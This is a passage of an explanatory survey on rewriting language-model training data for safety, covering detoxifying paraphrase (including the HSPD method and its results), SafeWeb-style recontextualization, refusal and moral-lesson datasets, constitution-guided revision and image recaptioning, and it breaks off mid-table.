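# Side effects of using language models to rewrite training corpora for safety

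## Rewriting training data instead of deleting it

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of documents. It becomes able to produce whatever is common in them, and web documents include many insults, slurs and working instructions for crime. Developers have usually removed the worst documents before training. Some now give them to another language model, the rewriter, and train on its output. The rewriter is meant to remove the harm and leave the rest of the original document, the source, unchanged, but in practice it changes other things too. Rewriting millions of documents therefore changes the make-up of the whole corpus.

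### Training stages and toxicity classifiers

Language models are trained in stages, each with its own kind of data. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The starting corpus for Marin, an open project that builds language models, has 152 public datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Midtraining follows, on a smaller and more selective mixture, and developers already rewrite some of this data. In the pipeline described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a generator rewrites chosen documents in various formats, a verifier compares the results with references, and candidates that fail are sent back for repair or discarded. Fine-tuning comes last and uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants, typically an instruction and a good response. Developers rewrite these as well.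 For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the rewriter to keep a question's background passages word for word and write a new answer.

People can't read 18 billion documents, so software screens them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers typically clean the raw text with heuristics to reduce harmful, private or copyrighted content. Word lists and blocked web addresses miss subtler kinds of harm, so some developers add a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how offensive or harmful a text is. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 and give a brief reason for each score. They trained a small classifier on those labels, ran a larger model (Qwen 2.5-7B) with the same scoring instructions, and kept the higher of the two scores for each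 document. Taking the higher score catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones, which a policy of rewriting would then alter unnecessarily.

### Delete, tag or rewrite

Deletion is the easiest way to handle a flagged document, and it may also be safer than trying to fix the model later. Maini and colleagues interpret the research as showing that training a finished model to behave well suppresses harmful knowledge only superficially, and that later attempts to make the model unlearn it mostly fail. Deleting the text before training avoids the need for unlearning. But deleting a page full of racial abuse may also remove a record of an event that few other pages mention. Filtering can also discard most of a corpus. Su, Kong and colleagues note in *Nemotron-CC* that the aggressive filters behind some well-known web corpora removed 90% of the data, though those filters select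 for quality, not safety.

A developer can instead keep the original wording and tag it. Maini and colleagues insert a marker into the training data to signal potentially harmful passages, so the model learns to associate the marker with such content. When the trained model generates text, separate software steers it towards continuations that make the marker unlikely. This method keeps all the knowledge in the corpus, but it also keeps all the harmful wording, and the steering only helps when whoever runs the model uses it.

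Developers rewrite harmful text to keep its knowledge without its wording, mainly through detoxifying paraphrase and recontextualization. A detoxifying paraphrase removes insults, slurs or threats and should otherwise mean the same as its source. Recontextualization keeps the subject of a harmful text but reframes it as an explanation, a warning or a lesson. Maini and colleagues chose recontextualization because removing unsafe pages would also discard historical and scientific facts. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also wanted to increase the supply of training data. In *Generative Data Refinement*, they point out that training sets are growing faster than the indexed web, while a great deal of user-generated text goes unused because it contains private information or abuse. Developers could train on this text if a model could clean it.

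In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared rewriting with redaction for privacy, not toxicity. They generated 10,000 profiles of fictional companies, each naming the current chief executive, which counted as public information, and the incoming one, which counted as private. They then fine-tuned small Gemini models on three versions of the profiles. The model trained on the raw profiles answered 32% of the public questions correctly and 26% of the private ones. Both figures fell to zero when a commercial detection service redacted personal names, whether or not they were private. When a language model rewrote the profiles instead, the fine-tuned model answered 25% of the public questions correctly, about a fifth fewer than with the raw profiles, and none of the private ones. This was an easy case because the private facts had their own labelled fields in each profile, whereas abuse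 in a forum post is rarely separate from the information around it.

Rewriting also takes more computation than the other options. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, it takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data, because the rewriter must process every token but skips the calculations that update a model's parameters. A developer can rewrite the corpus once and reuse it, and smaller rewriters need less computation.

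### A formal statement of the problem

Jiang and colleagues also define the task formally. Given a source document x, the rewriter g, which includes the model and its prompt, draws a rewrite y from a distribution g(y|x), so the same source can yield different rewrites on different runs. The function h(y) equals 1 if y meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The distance Δ(x, y) measures how much the rewrite differs from its source. The aim is a rewriter for which h(y) = 1 on every document and Δ(x, y) is as small as possible.

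Both conditions are necessary, because with h alone, a rewriter that turned every document into "The weather is mild today" would be perfect, and with Δ alone, the best rewriter would return every document untouched. Together they imply that a rewriter should leave a document unchanged if it already passes, but real rewriters break this rule fairly often. When Jiang and colleagues had a model remove personal data from 1.2 million lines of code, many of its errors were replacements of safe placeholder strings with other placeholders. In a few cases it replaced a variable name, which can break a program.

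The definition doesn't specify Δ, and the choice of Δ determines what counts as damage. An invented forum post might read, "That idiot Marsh voted against the tram line in March, and I'm done with her." The obvious repair is to delete "That idiot". If the rewriter also changes "against" to "for", the result is still very close to the original when measured in changed words, but it reports the opposite of what happened. The rewriter might instead produce "Residents may feel frustrated when a councillor such as Marsh votes against a tram line, as she did in March." This keeps hardly any of the wording, yet a distance that counts factual claims would register almost no change, even though the text no longer conveys the author's anger or that Marsh lost a supporter. That loss is acceptable if the model only needs to learn about tram votes, but not if it is meant to learn what voters think.

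A stricter safety criterion also forces the nearest acceptable rewrite further from the source. Maini and colleagues, for example, instructed their rewriter to make each sentence safe even when read in isolation, which is stricter than asking for a safe document. The distance is also harder to measure than safety. A toxicity classifier can stand in for h and score millions of rewrites with little compute, but no equally convenient tool measures Δ. In *Generative Data Refinement*, the rewriter is a prompted model, so keeping the distance small depends on its prompt.

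### What happens to the corpus as a whole

A student never learns from one rewrite in isolation. It learns from the statistics of the whole collection. If p(x) is the probability of drawing document x from the original corpus, then the probability of drawing document y from the rewritten corpus is

q(y) = Σₓ p(x) g(y|x)

which means: go through every source, take the chance that the rewriter turns it into y, and weight that chance by how common the source is. A document that nobody flags fits the same formula, since for that document g returns x itself with certainty. Suppose one document in a hundred is in a regional dialect, and the rewriter turns three out of four of these into standard English and never produces dialect from anything else. Dialect then makes up 0.01 × 0.25 of the new corpus, or 0.25%. The corpus has lost three quarters of its dialect text, although a reader who compared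 the documents pair by pair might find nothing wrong with any of them. A difference of this sort between p and q is a distribution shift.

Shifts can come from the flagging, the rewriter, and the way the developer mixes rewrites with other text. Flagging determines which documents the rewriter g changes. If a classifier scores some topic or some group's way of writing too high, g will change that material more than the rest, even if it rewrites each document well.

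A model that rewrites training data to remove private information can also change harmless text. On a test with 108 categories of personal data, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the private strings with a precision of 0.80, so roughly one in five of the numbers it changed was harmless, such as a scientific measurement. The commercial detector removed 53% with a precision of 0.52. Smaller models caught about as many private strings as Gemini Pro 1.5 but had significantly lower precision, which matters because developers can only afford to run small models over a whole corpus. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, a small Gemini model did better than the large one on both measures.

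The last step is to mix the rewritten corpus with unrewritten text. If a share λ of the training text is rewritten and the rest has distribution r, the student trains on λq(y) + (1 − λ)r(y). Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, tested such mixtures on C4, a standard corpus of English web pages, with quality as the aim. Models trained only on rephrased text averaged 1.8 to 5.5 points below a model trained on the original C4. Models trained on an equal mix of originals and rewrites averaged up to 1.7 points above it. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more than the averages. Rephrasing C4 as questions and answers raised the score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 28.0 to 31.7. It also cut the score on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage of fiction, from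 48.2 to 37.3. Adding the originals back brought the Lambada score up to 49.0.

Safety rewriting can use only part of this remedy, because the developer wants to keep the originals of flagged documents out of the training data. Only unflagged text can be mixed back in, and it will not contain anything found only in the flagged documents.

That loss is permanent. According to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, no processing of a message can increase the information it carries about its source. If a rewrite of the tram post drops "in March", no later model, filter or editor that works from the rewrite alone can recover the month. A model may still supply a date, but only from its own training data or by guessing. Jiang and colleagues cite the inequality to argue against purely synthetic data, which cannot contain more information than the datasets used to build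 its generator. They start from real documents partly to avoid that limit. The inequality also gives rewriting an advantage over deletion, because even a poor rewrite keeps some of the information that deletion would remove. However, rewriting can add a false date or a softened opinion to the corpus, which deletion cannot do.

### Rewriting web text at scale

Most large-scale rewriting has aimed to improve the quality of training data, not its safety. Developers want text from which a model learns more per token, and they judge the result by benchmark scores. The findings apply to safety rewriting only by analogy, though the two kinds of work share a method and some researchers. In 2024 Pratyush Maini, who later led *Safety Pretraining*, and colleagues published WRAP, a technique that rephrases web pages in set styles. Pieler and colleagues replicated it the same year. They cut each page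 into passages of at most 350 tokens and had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite them in one of four styles: for a toddler, in difficult scholarly prose, in the manner of Wikipedia, or as questions and answers. They then discarded passages that seemed to break off mid-sentence and joined the rest back into documents. The toddler version of C4 had 85 billion tokens, compared with 172 billion in the original.

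Su and colleagues applied the method at industrial scale in Nemotron-CC, combining rephrasing with looser filters to recover some of the text that stricter corpora had excluded. NVIDIA, which released the dataset, reports that it contains 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Variants soon followed. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) rewrote code and mathematics that others would have filtered out, and DatologyAI built a rephrasing system called BeyondWeb.

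In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to compare rewriting recipes, and released the best result as FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The prompt mattered most. Models trained on web pages recast as mathematical word problems scored 15.31 on average, against 13.77 for the best ordinary web corpus tested. The size of the rewriter mattered little above one billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter rewriter did slightly worse (14.76) than the one-billion-parameter one.

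Jiang and colleagues checked what their rewriters changed and found that small ones altered more of the harmless material, so we can't conclude that a one-billion-parameter model is good enough for safety rewriting. The two results are compatible because a benchmark average depends on how well the text teaches, whether or not it still agrees with its source. For example, a newspaper column rewritten as a word problem may be excellent arithmetic practice but keep nothing of the column's argument.

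More recent systems let a model decide what to do with each page. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of only 0.6 billion parameters to keep a page, edit out its noisy parts, delete it, or rewrite it if it is informative but badly written. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) introduced GC-LLM, in which a language model follows a plain-language description of useful training data and either turns a web page's raw code into training text or discards the page. From the same crawl, this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtered corpus, and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, and models trained on them predicted test text up to 12.9% better. Running a large model over the whole web costs too much, so Liang distilled its decisions into a chain of three small, fast models, which agrees with the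 large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page, and used it to build a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. The description in GC-LLM concerns usefulness, but a developer could just as easily add a paragraph on slurs or weapons.

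## How text is rewritten for safety

Rewriting for safety uses the same method as rewriting for quality but with different instructions, which largely determine how much of each source can be kept. A model told only to remove insults can leave most of a post unchanged. A model told to turn the post into a school lesson must write a new text on the same subject, and one told to turn it into a refusal may keep only the topic.

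### Detoxifying paraphrase

A basic detoxifying paraphrase needs only a prompt. Jiang and colleagues tried this on /pol/, a board on the website 4chan notorious for racist and sexist posts. They picked 100,000 discussion threads at random and took one message and a reply to it from each. For every pair, they instructed Gemini Pro 1.5 to list any true facts about the world, turn each fact into a question and answer, and then rewrite both messages in neutral language. The rewrite had to keep the facts, the colloquial flavour and as much other detail as possible, and add no opinions or comments. The model can draw on its list of facts as it rewrites, but it makes no such list of opinions, which make up much of what people post on a political board.

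Jiang and colleagues scored the results with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that rates texts from 0 to 1. The mean score fell from 0.19 to 0.13 after rewriting. They also had Gemini generate 100,000 harmless online exchanges on topics such as geocaching and the sound of old printers. These averaged 0.14, about the same as the rewritten 4chan posts. However, the original mean was low for such a notorious board, which suggests that the classifier rated many of the posts as inoffensive even before they were rewritten. The average also doesn't show how the scores of the most toxic posts changed.

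A toxicity score also doesn't measure whether a rewrite is accurate. One user wrote that the best electric motors were far behind diesel engines in torque, adding "maybe in another few years". The message contained no insult, but the rewriter changed it anyway, and the new version includes the claim that the technology "is improving rapidly".

### HSPD: penalizing toxic words during rewriting

A developer who uses only a prompt relies on the rewriter's judgement of which words are harmful. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also penalised toxic tokens during generation and ranked the finished candidates. Their pipeline, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), takes its input from the gender, sexual orientation, race and religion categories of a public dataset of hateful statements about social groups.

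Shao and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". Their prompt includes one example, in which "this is a terrible fact" becomes "this is a bad fact". Despite the pipeline's name, the prompt doesn't include an instruction to preserve the meaning, so the later steps have to do that. They also write the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues straight into the rewritten text.

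The penalty requires a second model, so Shao and colleagues trained a very small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the raw hate speech until it could predict that text well. This "toxic" model runs alongside the rewriter, Qwen2.5-3B, but none of its own text enters the corpus. The two models share a vocabulary, so their predictions can be compared token by token.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. HSPD measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities and computes the strength of the penalty from it:

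α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

When the two models agree exactly, α is 0. It rises towards 1 as they diverge, which Shao and colleagues treat as a sign that toxic wording is likely at this point in the sentence. The value of α also determines how many tokens to penalize. If the vocabulary has V tokens, HSPD selects αV of them, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. It takes the tokens whose probability under the toxic model most exceeds their probability under the rewriter. The adjusted logit for token i is then

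s′ᵢ = sᵢ − α · mᵢ · |zᵢ|

where sᵢ is the rewriter's logit, zᵢ is the toxic model's logit, and mᵢ is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. In words, each selected token loses a fraction α of the size of its score in the toxic model, and all other tokens keep their scores. Suppose δ is 0.5, which makes α about 0.29. A slur with a logit of 8 in the rewriter and 10 in the toxic model drops to about 5.1, and it becomes roughly 18 times less likely relative to a token without a penalty.

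HSPD adapts contrastive decoding, which rules out every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's and adjusts the scores of the rest. Shao and colleagues argue that this suppresses too much and can produce nonsense in detoxification. Their own selection is gentler but still fairly broad, since an α of 0.29 can penalize up to 29% of the vocabulary.

The rewriter produces several candidates for each source. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, and Shao and colleagues sample three rewrites at each of six temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. They rank the 18 candidates by

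Score(x, y) = λ(1 − t(y)) + (1 − λ) sim(x, y)

Here t(y) is the toxicity of the rewrite as scored by Detoxify, an open-source classifier. A separate model computes sim(x, y), the similarity between source and rewrite, by turning each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing the two lists. With λ at 0.5, both terms count equally.

This score replaces the formal problem's two conditions, that the rewrite be safe and that it stay close to the source, with a single trade-off. A candidate with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.825, while one with a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.80. The pipeline can therefore select the more toxic of two rewrites, and it has no threshold to prevent this.

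Embedding similarity is also a weak test of meaning, because two texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they disagree. Shao and colleagues publish some rewrites that clearly change the meaning of the original. An obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which is close to the opposite. A threat to stab the members of a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly", with no mention of their religion. The rewriter replaced an antisemitic slur but kept the conspiracy theory around it, producing "the Jews have taken control". The rewritten texts also had a smaller vocabulary, losing ordinary words such as "waterfall", "pillow" and "informative" along with slurs and misspellings.

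### Testing the HSPD results

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the rewritten texts and then gave them prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about various groups. For each prompt they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Their main measure, toxicity probability, is the chance that Detoxify scores at least one of the 25 above 0.5. On GPT2-XL, an old and fairly small model, fine-tuning lowered toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18. The abstract reports a drop from 0.42 to 0.18, where 0.42 is the score of the best earlier detoxification methods. The average score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to 0.20, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier methods.

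The table gives the toxicity probability for the four categories of hate speech in the rewritten data, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Student model | Toxicity, untouched | Toxicity, best earlier method | Toxicity, HSPD | MMLU, untouched | MMLU, HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
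| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 44.2% |

The effect carried over to statements about people with disabilities, a category missing from the rewritten data. GPT2-XL's score in this category fell from 0.40 to 0.19. On OPT-6.7B, an earlier method, UNIDETOX, did slightly better than HSPD in the same category (0.18 against 0.19).

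The student models' output became somewhat less fluent and varied. In LLaMA2-7B's continuations, perplexity, which measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text, rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.41 to 0.21. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detoxification can make a model's output more conservative and formulaic.

When the parts of the pipeline were tested separately, their effects depended on the student model. On GPT2-XL, the prompt alone reduced toxicity probability only from 0.54 to 0.48, and adding the token penalty reduced it to 0.26. Ranking three candidates instead of accepting the first raised the similarity between rewrites and sources from 0.847 to 0.869, but toxicity rose slightly, to 0.28. For the larger students, most of the reduction came from the prompt. Falcon-7B went from 0.59 to 0.18 with prompting alone, compared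 with 0.13 for the full pipeline. On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary contrastive decoding did as well as HSPD (0.15 against 0.16). The penalty also had almost no effect when the rewriter was a 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer with a capable rewriter may gain little from it.

Shao and colleagues present HSPD as a way to clean pretraining data so that a model never learns the toxicity. But they tested it by fine-tuning existing models, which had already learned from ordinary web data, rather than by pretraining one on rewritten text. The fine-tuning used only 640 rewritten passages of no more than 256 tokens each, and it is a form of post-training, the approach they criticize for leaving toxic knowledge in place. The experiment shows that a few hundred polite versions of hate speech can change how a model continues a hateful prompt, but not what a model would be like if it had never been trained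 on the originals. The comparisons also lack a model fine-tuned on 640 ordinary, harmless passages, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on rewriting hate speech in particular.

Another problem is that Detoxify both helps select the rewrites used to train the student and scores the student's output. If it misses some harmful text, such as politely worded conspiracy theories, the pipeline will favour that text and the final score won't reveal the mistake. Shao and colleagues made one check that doesn't depend on Detoxify, counting how often the student used 50 word stems typical of the original hate speech. The rate fell by 40%, from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens, while toxicity probability fell by two thirds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the list includes everyday words such as "just" and "think", so the word count supports the direction of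 the result more than its size. A second classifier or a panel of human readers would be a better test, and Shao and colleagues list the lack of systematic human evaluation among their limitations.

Some of the fine-tuned model's output was also too short to be offensive. Out of 63,625 continuations, the number of empty ones rose from 723 to 1,073 and the number with one to ten tokens rose from 2,182 to 4,713, a combined increase from 4.6% to 9.1% of the total. Empty continuations count as non-toxic, which makes the result look slightly better. But short output can't explain most of the drop, because a prompt only counts as safe if all 25 of its continuations stay below the threshold, and more than 90% of continuations were still longer than ten tokens.

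### Recontextualization

Paraphrasing does little to make a text safer when its claims are harmful, as with the conspiracy theory that survived paraphrasing. Recontextualization suits such texts better. The largest example is SafeWeb, a corpus of about 100 billion tokens that Maini and colleagues made for *Safety Pretraining*. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and used each page's 0-to-5 safety score to decide what to do with it.

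| Score | Typical content, according to the scoring prompt | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol | Recontextualized for SafeWeb |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer, brief mentions of political or religious beliefs | Recontextualized for SafeWeb |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Recontextualized for SafeWeb |
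| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could cause harm | Turned into refusals for RefuseWeb, then into articles for Moral Education |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes, private information | Same as 4 |

Many pages with a score of 1 or 2 are not harmful in any ordinary sense. A local news story that mentions a councillor's religion could receive a 2, and the pipeline would rewrite it along with pages that contain stereotypes. The difference between a 3 and a 4 matters even more, because the pipeline turns a page scored 3 into a lesson about its subject and a page scored 4 into a refusal to discuss it. A one-point classifier error can therefore determine whether the facts on a page have any chance of surviving. In the scoring prompt's example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government gets a 4.

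Maini and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite pages for SafeWeb. They wrote 12 prompts for different formats, and the software picked one at random for each page. The formats include a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED talk, a children's video, a conversation between two friends and one between a parent and child. Because the choice doesn't depend on the page's content, a caption under a photograph of a lynching can become a bedtime-style talk between mother and child.

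These prompts share most of their rules. The rewriter must make each sentence safe when read on its own, keep all the core ideas, and explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive. Several prompts also require a positive or reassuring ending. The intended audience is almost always middle-school children, which affects vocabulary and tone even on pages written for historians or doctors.

Maini and colleagues arrived at these instructions by trial and error. In an early version, they prompted a larger Llama model to summarize the main points and avoid explicit details, but the output often skipped important information. A second version, which called for a disclaimer and an educational framing, produced long-winded text that still left out key points. The best results came from a prompt for a script that a teacher could read aloud to impressionable students. The researchers also showed GPT-4o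 some of the rewrites and asked what was missing and how to improve the prompt.

The successful prompt gives the rewriter conflicting instructions, to "filter out" harmful content at its discretion and not to eliminate any of the ideas. On a page about how a wartime government spread a racist myth, the myth is both the harmful content and the thing to learn. The 8-billion-parameter rewriter has to resolve such conflicts page by page. Maini and colleagues judged that the teacher's script preserved more factual information than the earlier versions, but they don't report what proportion of facts were preserved.

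The SafeWeb researchers counted phrases associated with crime, violence and other harms, and found far fewer in SafeWeb than in the original web text. They argue that the count shouldn't reach zero, since a text can't explain a massacre without mentioning it. Word counts and toxicity classifiers are therefore less useful here than for paraphrase, because a good lesson and a harmful page may share much of their vocabulary. Better evidence comes from models trained on the data. Training on SafeWeb as well as the safest pages lowered the models' attack success rate, the share of harmful requests they comply with.

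### The critique-and-revise loop

In constitution-guided rewriting, the developer gives the rewriter a written list of principles without specifying how they apply to each text. The method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which used it to revise a chatbot's answers. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. They then instructed the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the resulting critique was that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they instructed it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, the new version advised against hacking.

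Bai and colleagues could repeat the loop because the revised answer has the same format as the first. They wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each round, and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

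The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Further revisions kept raising the harmlessness score that a separate model gave the answers, but the helpfulness score fell. Using more principles made no clear difference to harmlessness, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique and revised the answer directly. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even when the revisions were better than the originals, so anyone auditing a rewritten corpus can't rely on them to show what was wrong with the original text.

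In the wifi example, the revision keeps nothing from the first answer. This does no harm, because the model had just generated that answer and nobody needs a record of it. Applied to a web page, the same loop would also discard the page's contents.

Developers still use the loop on model answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes templates in which one prompt produces a critique with a list of required changes and another tells the reviser to address only those points. The reviser must also keep the answer short, a requirement unrelated to safety that will affect the style of everything the student is trained on. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) introduces a method in which the trained model runs the loop within its own reasoning. The model drafts an answer, checks it against the principles the user or developer supplies, and revises it before replying.

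*Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites existing answers on sensitive topics. Human experts made small edits where those were enough, and rewrote answers whose conclusions or framing went against a document called the Public AI Constitution. To produce more data, three open models rewrite each answer under the same constitution, and a judge model discards revisions that are out of date, evasive or vague. In training, the revision is the preferred answer and the original is the rejected one. Because the rewrite is often meant to change an answer's stance, similarity to the source would be the wrong measure of success.

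### Refusals and moral lessons from web pages

To create RefuseWeb, Maini and colleagues used written guidelines to rewrite web pages that scored 4 or 5. The guidelines are much shorter than a constitution and mainly describe a good refusal, so this is constitution-guided rewriting only in a loose sense. The rewriter turns each page into a dialogue in which a user makes a request based on the page's harmful elements. The assistant respectfully acknowledges the request without judging the person, declines it, briefly explains what is wrong with it, and suggests an alternative where appropriate. The researchers then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles, such as student and teacher, to add variety.

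The RefuseWeb prompt doesn't include an instruction to keep the facts on the page. RefuseWeb does nearly the opposite of a detoxifying paraphrase, because it bases the user's request on the harmful part of the page, and the rest has no obvious place in the dialogue.

Moral Education is one step further from the original web text than RefuseWeb, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced it by rewriting the RefuseWeb dialogues as short, third-person educational articles. The prompt directs the model to focus on the ethical principle rather than the particular exchange. In an invented example, a web page abuses immigrants and also reports that a local factory closed in 2009. The dialogue might show a user asking for help with an insulting post and an assistant declining, and the article might then explain the value of respectful language online. The dialogue leaves out the factory, so the article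 can't mention it. Such data may teach a student model how to behave, but it can't replace the information in the original pages.

### Adding a constitution without replacing the text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied a full constitution to web documents without changing their wording. From about 500 million documents, they selected all that scored 3 or higher on the safety classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, plus a random set of harmless documents with the same number of tokens. This gave 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the collection. They included the harmless documents so that the student model wouldn't learn to express its values only after reading something harmful.

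For each document, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B received the constitution and a set of writing guidelines. It wrote a short first-person comment that considers the text in light of the constitution and cites any relevant articles. Software then inserted the comment at a random point in the document, after a marker that signals a change of speaker. The comments average 53 tokens and together added only 0.55% to the training data. During pretraining, the student model learns to predict both the document and the comment.

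Like tagging, this method keeps all of the source text, including the slurs and dangerous instructions, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to prevent the student model from learning them.

The comments can still misrepresent a document, because the model that writes them sees only the text before the insertion point. This matches what the student will have read by then, but it's a poor basis for judging an argument. If an essay quotes a racist speech at length, a comment inserted after the quotation may condemn a view that the essay goes on to rebut.

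### Generating documents from a specification

Developers also use constitutions and specifications to produce training documents from scratch. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a short specification describes a fact, a rule or a motivation that the student should learn. A model then writes documents about it in many formats, on many subjects and for many audiences. The experiments used between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining data, half of it these synthetic documents and half ordinary pretraining text. *SpecAlign* (2026) introduced a system that turns the specifications published by AI companies into pairs of responses, one that follows a rule and one that breaks it.

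The results may look much like Moral Education articles, but they are generated differently. A rewriter draws its output from g(y|x), where x is the source document, while these systems draw theirs from g(y|s), where s is a specification that can be used to generate thousands of documents. Without a source, a developer can't use the distance Δ(x, y) to keep the output faithful, and can only check whether it agrees with the specification and with what is true in general. The variety of the output also has to come from the generator and its prompts, whereas a rewriter starts from a different document each time.

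## Recaptioning of image datasets

Recaptioning changes the text paired with each picture in an image dataset, but not the picture. Text-to-image models learn from these pairs to draw what a prompt describes, and vision-language models learn to describe a picture or answer questions about it. A new caption has to agree with both the old caption and the picture, but may agree with only one. As with text datasets, most of the evidence on side effects comes from work on quality rather than safety.

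### Why developers replace web captions

The text beside a web image is seldom meant to describe it. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) gives examples as uninformative as "Italien - Ligurien" and "Image Not Found". Filters that keep only well-matched pairs discard 60% to 90% of the data, including many useful pictures. A captioning model can make those pictures usable by writing captions that match them. Nguyen and colleagues measured the match with CLIP, a model that scores how similar a text is to an image. Generated captions had a mean similarity of 0.251, compared with 0.208 for the web captions.

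A generated caption can match an image better than the original caption and still give a model less information. In an example from *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), the web caption was "Blood Donor Cats" and the generated one was "A cat with a white nose and white whiskers is looking up." The generated caption describes the picture accurately, but a model can't learn from it that cats donate blood.

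### What the captioning model has to work with

The simplest method gives the captioning model only the image. The model can describe what is visible and anything it recognizes, but a name, date or place that appears only in the web caption is lost. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun et al., 2023) gives an example in which a male Northern Cardinal feeding a fledgling became "Two birds sitting on a tree branch." It attributes part of the loss to the captioning models' training data. Conceptual Captions, a widely used dataset, replaced names with general terms, so Justin Timberlake at a named festival in Tennessee became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". A model trained on such captions learns to leave names out even when it could recognize the person.

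A second method, LaCLIP, has a language model improve the old caption without seeing the image. The model has the names this time, but it has to guess what the picture shows. It turned "Wedding Day Blackboard" into a description of a romantic, vintage-style photo of two people with a chalkboard message behind them, while the caption made from the image described a sign asking for advice and wishes. Developers most want to replace poor captions, but the less information a web caption contains, the more the model has to invent.

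Meta still uses text-only rewriting, but as a second step. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that captions generated from videos improved retrieval (matching texts to videos) but made the trained model worse at classifying videos. They suspected the cause was repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the captions, and had a small Llama model rewrite them "vividly" in under thirty words. This removed the repetition, but a rewriter without access to the video can't check the vivid details it adds.

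CapsFusion combines an image's web caption with one generated from the image. Yu and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to merge the two, explaining that web captions contain real-world details in poor grammar, while generated captions are well formed but may be vague or false. They instructed it to keep the details from the web caption and not simply join the sentences. ChatGPT was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a million of its answers to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In a human evaluation of 100 cases, the smaller model did as well as ChatGPT or better in 80. They then used it to merge the captions of about 128 million images.

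To compare the methods, Yu and colleagues trained vision-language models on the same images with different captions. The COCO score in the table measures how closely a model's captions resemble the human-written captions in COCO, a standard image collection. SEED-Bench is a multiple-choice test about images.

| Training captions | COCO score, 10 million pairs | COCO score, 50 million | COCO score, 100 million | SEED-Bench, all questions | SEED-Bench, reading text in images |
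|---|---|---|---|---|---|
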